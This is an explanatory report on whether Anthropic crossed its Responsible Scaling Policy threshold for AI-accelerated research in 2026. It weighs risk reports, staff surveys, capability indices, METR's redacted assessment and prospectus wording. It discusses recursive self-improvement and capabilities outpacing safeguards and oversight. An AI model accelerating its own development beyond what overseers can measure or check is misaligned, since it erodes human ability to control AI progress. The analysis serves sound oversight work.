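Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the rewritten RSP, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The company reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "not at (or very close to)" the point where it could fully automate AI research. Anthropic considered this sufficient, so it did not separately examine how its researchers were using the model.

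It listed five pieces of evidence:

- On the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 problems on average.
- In an internal set of tasks that involve speeding up machine-learning code and training small models, it reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks.
- In a second internal set, made up of scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613.
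- None of 16 technical staff thought that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.
- Anthropic's plots of model performance over time showed "relatively steady" exponential progress over the past year or so.

The two internal test sets gave little support to the conclusion. The designer of the second had decided that a score below 0.6 would let Anthropic rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above 0.6, so the test could no longer rule this out, but the score did not prove that the model was that good.

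The staff survey therefore mattered a great deal. Anthropic asked staff whether three months of work on supporting tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These answers bear on the substitution route, in which the model replaces people, but a model that replaces no one can still speed up everyone's work.

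The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The median estimate was 100%, or twice as much work. This does not mean that progress doubled, for the reason Anthropic later gave in its footnote to the threshold.

Only the plots addressed the pace of progress directly. As with effective compute, Anthropic asked how many times more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. Progress is steady if that multiple stays the same over equal periods and accelerating if it grows. This method can detect a change of pace but not its cause. Anthropic described the work as early-stage and had low confidence in the result.

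The most relevant evidence was also the least certain. METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

### April 2026: a jump that Anthropic credited to people

Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, that the model had improved more than the earlier steady trend predicted. The company attributed the extra gains to human research, not to help from AI.

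Anthropic was using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. The index comes closer to measuring the "aggregate capabilities" in the RSP than any single test does. But it measures only what its benchmarks test, and one model scoring above the trend line could reflect either a brief spurt or the start of a faster trend.

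The cause of the jump mattered as much as its size, because under the definition Anthropic introduced later that month, a doubling counts only if automation is a plausible and substantial cause. Outsiders could see the scores, but only Anthropic knew which ideas had produced the gains and who had thought of them.

In the early weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, there were several claims that the model had made large contributions to research. Anthropic concluded that these claims had not held up.

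### June 2026: how much work Claude was doing

Favaro and Clark's essay *When AI builds itself* contained far more internal data than the February report. The main figures were these:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | more than 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
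| Staff's estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | not given | 4 times as much (March 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

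**Code.** Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase. To get the 80% figure, Anthropic counted the lines it could trace to Claude among those merged into its production software. Favaro and Clark considered the figure conservative, because the tracing missed some of Claude's work and the lines not traced to Claude included files that other software had generated. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code.

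AI can help write most of a company's code without doubling its output. In *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, an undated product announcement, Anthropic wrote that 70–90% of its code was being written with the help of Claude Code, its coding agent. The number of merged pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer, one measure of output, had risen by 67%.

Favaro and Clark called the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. They also used inconsistent baselines, comparing the latest figure with the average for 2021 to 2025 in the introduction but with 2024 in the body of the essay. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose, so the two baselines should give somewhat different multiples.

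Some of the extra code also went into work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of research time, because Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

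**Staff estimates.** The fourfold figure is the median estimate from 130 employees in research teams, who compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without AI, on the kinds of project they would have been working on anyway. This restriction excludes some of the extra, low-priority work. Favaro and Clark still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

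In February, Anthropic had asked a different and much smaller group about a different model, so comparing this with February's median doesn't establish that AI's contribution had doubled in a month or two.

**Tests of research skills.** Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Favaro and Clark warned against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The test shows rapid improvement at one part of research, in which someone else has already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

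Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research, a skill closer to what still holds back full automation. It found moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude then judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked those cases because the researcher had done poorly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The first result is useful for comparing successive Claude models, but it does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

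In a separate project, Anthropic tested whether Claude could run a whole investigation. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

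Favaro and Clark also argued that models were improving faster than before. They used METR's measure of the longest software tasks that a model completes about half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes people. That length had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling roughly every four months. Growth was about 1.75 times as fast (7 ÷ 4), a large acceleration but less than a doubling of the pace.

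The essay's examples make the trend look less regular. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Between these models, task length grew roughly 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. The measure also covers only software tasks and does not separate AI's contribution from those of staff and computing power.

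Favaro and Clark thought recursive self-improvement could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They expected acceleration to compound even if Claude never became good at choosing research directions. In their view, most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If Claude handled nearly all of that work, each researcher could direct much more of it.

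They admitted that if AI systems began to build their successors, people might be unable to make the tools needed to know "which trendline we are actually on". On November 2, Anthropic described a milder form of this problem in the amended prospectus, writing that it had failed to notice an acceleration in time.

### August 2026: faster, but by less than a factor of two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14. It covered events only up to July 15, almost four months before the November determination. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

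The report covered the released model Mythos 5 and two internal models that Anthropic called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5. Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on it for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

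Anthropic now said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. Speeds of 1.3 times and 1.9 times the rate without AI would both fit that description. The company therefore judged that it had not met the threshold. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", one step above February's "very low".

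Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its best internal tests could no longer track the models' progress, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reported. Axios quotes the company as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, a better model gets almost the same score. Anthropic could still use such a test to establish a minimum level of capability, but not to measure improvement beyond it.

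The lower confidence therefore meant that Anthropic had become less able to detect a doubling in progress, and was not evidence that a doubling had occurred.

#### A harder test and an overall index

Anthropic had a newer test, CoBench, on which the models still had room to improve. It consists of problems that arose inside Anthropic and that staff have already solved. The model has to find the root cause. Mowshowitz reported these scores:

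| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so these scores may understate the share of everyday problems the models can handle. But diagnosing a problem someone has already identified is easier than deciding which problems deserve attention. The test is relevant to the substitution route, though a high score alone would not show that progress was faster.

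On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead Mowshowitz estimated at about a month of progress. On CoBench, its lead was 12.5 percentage points. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had specialised Model 2 for internal work and not given it the usual range of general skills. If so, the index understates how much the model could help with research. But the RSP threshold concerns overall capabilities, so a model that is unusually good at research counts mainly through its effect on later models.

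Anthropic's Opus models were on the index's long-term trend line, and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic still did not think AI had caused the jump to Mythos. Mowshowitz found the nearly straight line hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was already speeding up research substantially. One possible explanation, which he considered a stretch, is that progress was also getting harder, and AI's help partly made up for the resulting slowdown. In that case, AI could be contributing a lot even though the line is nearly straight. Under Anthropic's July revision of the RSP, such a case would not meet the threshold.

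#### A doubling as an early warning

In the same report, Anthropic described a doubling as "a potential early warning" that AI research could compound quickly enough to produce the equivalent of 1,000 to 10 billion times more computing power within a year.

How early the warning would come depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the ninefold yearly gain from Anthropic's example in the RSP, doubling the pace gives an 81-fold gain, and a 1,000-fold gain would require about 3.1 times the baseline pace. If the baseline is the 35-fold yearly gain that Anthropic estimated in 2024, doubling the pace already gives a gain of more than 1,000-fold, so the warning would come at the same time as the lower end of the danger.

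Anthropic repeated the "low" rating when it later released Claude Fable 5.1, writing that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers and that its effect on the speed of internal research was "in line with current trends". This is consistent with acceleration, because the August trend already included some.

### October 2026: the figures in the prospectus

In the October S-1, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 90% of its code contributions in September. LeMagIT titled its French article on the filing *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

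The rise from more than 80% in May could have come with a large increase in total output or with none. When the share is already that high, a small rise can accompany a large increase in volume. Suppose that engineers write 10,000 lines themselves in both months. At 80%, Claude writes another 40,000, and the total is 50,000. At 90%, Claude writes 90,000, and the total doubles to 100,000. But the share would also rise from 80% to 90% if the total stayed at 50,000 and the engineers wrote half as much as before.

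It is also unclear whether "code contributions" means the same as the merged production code in the June essay. Anthropic's leaders had already been citing 90% or more on a broader count, so part of the apparent rise could come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

Two much larger figures for September, reportedly also from the prospectus, are unconfirmed: that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code as the 2024 average, and that internal use of Claude had grown more than 250-fold since January.

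If the first figure is right and comparable with the June essay's, code per engineer grew more than fivefold between the second quarter and September. Nothing else Anthropic had published suggests that the pace of progress rose fivefold. It is more likely that agents were writing much more code with less direction from people, and that some of it was experimental or disposable.

The usage figure would be an even less direct measure of progress. An agent that works for hours, or starts other agents, uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. A 250-fold rise could therefore come from a change in how staff use Claude, or from many attempts at the same task. The rise would show that Anthropic's research relied much more on Claude than it had in January, and would make it more plausible that AI was contributing substantially, but it would not show how much faster the models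 were improving.

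## What did METR find when it examined the evidence?

In May 2026, METR judged the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate. In November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate is the closest thing to an outside measurement for the pace route, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

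### May 2026: a sound conclusion with weak support

METR accepted Anthropic's February rating of "very low" risk but did not think the report had established it. Many of its objections concerned the staff survey. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, criticised the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no", which matters in a survey of only 16 people.

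METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any field. The lack of reports is weak evidence about work inside Anthropic, which outsiders seldom see.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report also relied heavily on material readers could not inspect, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. The review did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep this material private.

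METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options. It also recommended more "leading indicators", measures that change early enough to give warning. Six months later, Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence still came from lagging indicators.

### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a September essay for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable one, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

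METR's review ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

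METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's measurements. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities.

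METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How the capabilities index works

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The index places models on a common scale, even if they took different tests, by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it.

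METR plotted the scores against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) put the recent slope on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do, so doubling the slope meets the RSP's definition of a doubling.

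However, nobody can directly observe whether the step from 140 to 150 points is as large as the step from 130 to 140. The answer depends on what the analyst assumes about the difficulty of the tests, and assumptions that stretch the upper end of the scale make recent progress look faster.

### A pace of about two, with wide uncertainty

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The estimates were these:

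| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. METR tried several alternatives, which produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better shows how much the index can establish by itself.

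METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 but did not settle on either. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were at the time, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers could distort the comparison. The first explanation supports a figure near 1.4, and the second supports a figure nearer 1.9.

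Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models ruled out a single jump with the Mythos models followed by a return to the old pace, which one could still argue from the released models alone. Mowshowitz also wrote that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

METR's overall judgment also rests on evidence outside the index, most of which Anthropic redacted. The team was not unanimous. METR warned that an unusually slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

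### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was most confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic had been increasing its compute throughout, but steady growth helps to produce steady progress. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had also sped up, and METR, which had the internal figures, ruled that out.

That left better methods, more staff and the use of AI, which are much harder to separate. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

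The published interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring. A third researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

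METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon.

#### How much faster would researchers have to be?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

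In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had already considered a similar question, starting from Anthropic's report that engineers were merging eight times as much code. If each line was as useful as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed. The weak point is the assumption that each line was as useful as before, which Favaro and Clark had already warned against.

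Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the other direction, from the pace of progress back to the productivity of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has these steps:

1. Progress comes from more compute and from better algorithms. If growth in compute stays the same, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. In the RSP's example, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. Compute still supplies its usual factor of three, so algorithms must supply 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, and widened this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration were uncertain.
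2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the compute for experiments does not change, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. To discover algorithms two to three times as fast, researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate for the present was about 10 times.

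This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the polls are informal and Cotra said that substantially more or less than 10 was plausible. The second step also assumes that AI can do little to make better use of the same computing power, for example by choosing more informative experiments. If AI can do more than that, a smaller gain in labour would be enough.

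### The review of the August Risk Report

On November 5, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had said in the Risk Report that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

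METR had read a private version of the Risk Report that was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

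The public statement accurately described Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and Chan and Huamani quote its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### The estimates beside the threshold

Both 1.97 and 1.9 differ from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's figures are compatible with Anthropic having either met the threshold in October or fallen clearly short of it.

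METR compared recent progress with an earlier period, but the RSP also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect now without AI's help. METR's guess about AI's contribution gives a rough idea of that expected pace.

Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier one, so the actual pace is only about 1.7 times the pace without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier one to be double the pace without AI.

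That calculation assumes AI didn't help with research in the earlier period, although Anthropic's staff were already using coding agents in 2025. If those agents were speeding up research significantly, a doubling would be easier to reach.

METR's evidence is also narrower than the threshold, which concerns the overall capabilities of AI systems. METR acknowledged that progress might have accelerated only on tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade, not on "messy" ones that are harder to define.

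### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that text had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

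METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. They include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The omissions affect several of the main findings:

- Readers can examine the index results but not most of the other evidence for an overall pace of about two.
- They cannot check the 80% estimate. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for it are among the redactions.
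- METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.
- METR saw forecasts for a future model and could not publish them. Anthropic cited expectations for future models in its determination five days later.

METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Full disclosure would have let other experts debate how to interpret the redacted evidence, but it might not have settled the matter. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

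Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the RSP, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it an incentive to soften such criticism.

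### November 20: capabilities become harder to measure

Two weeks later, METR published new tests of public models from Anthropic and other developers. The update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR added more open-ended tasks to its earlier measure of task length, as well as tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

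In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence of how much of that work AI can take over.

These difficulties could make an estimate of the pace too high or too low. METR had noted that models were approaching the maximum scores on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which can hide further progress. But an index built from easily graded tasks will overstate general progress if models' judgment is improving more slowly.

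### How others read the assessment

Cotra thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, and called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement and was mainly surprised by other people's surprise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

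Both extrapolations assume that faster progress will keep causing still faster progress. The public index results show that the slope increased, but not that it will keep increasing.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted the redactions, the wide range of estimates and the reliance on tasks with clear answers, but still considered the central finding significant.

The blogger nostalgebraist more directly questioned whether coding agents caused the speedup in Anthropic's models, pointing out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar change. Their rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and stayed at the new level. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same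 benefit from large-scale training in reasoning a year later.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a change in training methods can sustain a faster pace of progress by itself. This is partly compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but fits less well with its view that AI had become the main reason progress was still fast in 2026. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed the possibility that training methods explained the continued pace.

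dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one also fitted the data well. dprkay suspected that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had reached two only recently, but allowed that the apparent pattern might be noise.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questioned what such benchmarks show about real research. Naam converted index scores into the length of task that a model should complete 80% of the time. These lengths were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models managed in the company's own work, and 41 times as long for Google's. A constant gap would not affect an estimate of acceleration, because it would lower the earlier and later results alike. But Naam found that the gap was widening, which would mean abilities in real work were growing more slowly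 than the index implies. The data come from OpenAI and Google, so they do not show whether the same is true at Anthropic.

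## How can the threshold be met when no current model meets it?

Anthropic can meet the AI research threshold if it expects the pace of AI progress to double, even if none of its existing models meets the threshold by itself. This is why two documents that appeared a day apart seem to contradict each other. In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, and in the November 10 amendment it wrote that the company itself had.

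Zinner concluded that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The RSP's text supports this reading but does not show whether Anthropic had good reason for its expectation.

### What Anthropic concluded about Mythos 5.2

The system card covers two products, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's conclusion about automated research therefore applies to both.

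Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to standing in for all of its research scientists and engineers, so the model did not meet the threshold by the substitution route. Overall, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted by Zinner). The uncertainty therefore probably concerned the model's effect on the pace of progress.

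In July, Anthropic had been more definite about Claude Opus 5, saying in the summary of its model card that it "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold". Part of the reasoning was that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as an existing model, Mythos 5. A comparison like this can show that a new model is not a large improvement on the last one, but the pace route depends on whether improvements are coming more often than they used to, which the comparison can't show.

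METR (2026) contributed a summary of its own tests to the Mythos 5.2 card. It had used an early version of the model, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher, and it recorded its observations on September 23. It considered the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. The main evidence from its tests was the model's strong performance on a task based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

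METR was unsure whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. That assessment supports Anthropic's conclusion on the substitution route. It has little bearing on the pace route, because a model can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR wrote the summary before finishing its study of acceleration at Anthropic and referred readers to that study for the broader picture. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

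METR's study also includes the early version of Mythos 5.2, as "Model 3 Early". So Anthropic judged the model by itself in the card, while METR considered it as one of a series, and a model can be part of an accelerating series without meeting the threshold.

### One model and a trend across models

A test score measures what a model can do, while the pace of progress is how quickly scores rise from one model to the next. For example, a model that scores 120 on a hypothetical index has the same abilities whether its predecessor scored 110 a year earlier or a month earlier. Anthropic needs the scores and dates of several models to measure the pace.

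A further invented example shows how a company could reach both of Anthropic's conclusions within a day. Suppose that the company uses each new model in its own research:

| Model | Status | Pace of progress while the company uses it, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A | released | 1.3 times |
| B | newly released | 1.7 times |
| C | still in training | 2.2 times (expected) |

In the system card for model B, the company could accurately write that B had not met the threshold. The next day, it could determine that it expected progress to double once its researchers were using C. Under the RSP, the company would then meet the threshold, provided that automation was a plausible and substantial cause and that the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration. C would not have to be finished or be able to replace the researchers.

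In parts of the policy, Anthropic applies the threshold to particular models rather than to trends. It introduces the threshold as a description of "AI systems that can fully automate" research or dramatically accelerate it, and later calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold. A determination about a trend does not identify any such model, and the policy doesn't explain which model, if any, should then get the label. This matters because some of the policy's requirements depend on whether a model is "highly capable".

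Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the card's decision on biological weapons and tentatively with its rating of misalignment risk, but disagreed with its decision on automated research. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers there, since METR had estimated only days earlier that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before.

That estimate is a good reason to think Anthropic was near or past the threshold. It is a weaker objection to a finding about one model, because most of the acceleration could have come from earlier models and other causes. But Mowshowitz has a point about the impression the card gave, since someone who read only the card on November 9 would have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. The card's only hint otherwise was a promise to publish more on overall trends.

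### The prospectus's phrases and the policy's

Anthropic did not copy the definition from the RSP into the prospectus. Some of its phrases for investors match the policy closely, while others are looser or concern something else:

| Phrase or warning in the prospectus | Nearest wording in the RSP | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| "significant acceleration in our rate of development" | "double the rate of progress" | Looser, with no minimum size |
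| "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" | "dramatic acceleration", with automation as a plausible and substantial cause | Same condition, but more certain about the cause |
| "what we expect from future models" | "observe or expect" | Match |
| "our overall rate of progress" | progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" | Close, though the RSP does not mention only Anthropic's progress |
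| "made a determination" | "if we determine" | Match |
| Safeguards may fall behind capabilities | Nothing in the definition | A separate risk |

In the November 2 amendment, as Rijo quotes it, Anthropic put "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in quotation marks and presented it as a term that the RSP defines. The threshold's definition does not contain that phrase, so an investor who looked for it would have had to recognise it as a summary of the pace route. The summary also leaves out the low standard of proof, which is only that much of the doubling could plausibly be attributed to automation.

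#### "Significant acceleration" can be much less than a doubling

On November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. This doesn't imply that the company had crossed its threshold without noticing. "Significant" has no fixed size here, and a 30% rise in the pace could qualify. The phrase also covers acceleration from any cause, including hiring and better training methods.

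Anthropic has not said which acceleration it missed, but its publications suggest it may have been the one that began in 2025. Its February Risk Report described progress over the previous year or so as relatively steady, but METR later dated the start of the faster pace to October 2025, four months before that report. Zinner notes that in August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it considered its models "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" into 2026. If this was the acceleration Anthropic missed, it probably did not meet the threshold at the time, because AI was not the main cause.

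There is separate evidence that Anthropic may have recognised a doubling late. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to determine that it had. However, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed by then.

#### Safeguards are not part of the definition

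Anthropic warned investors that its models' capabilities could increase faster than its security and alignment measures. The threshold depends on how much AI speeds up progress, not on whether those safeguards keep up, so the November 10 determination is not a finding that they have fallen behind. Anthropic would meet the threshold if AI doubled the pace of progress, even if the safeguards kept up. If the pace rose by only half while work on safeguards stalled, the danger could be greater, but Anthropic would not meet the threshold.

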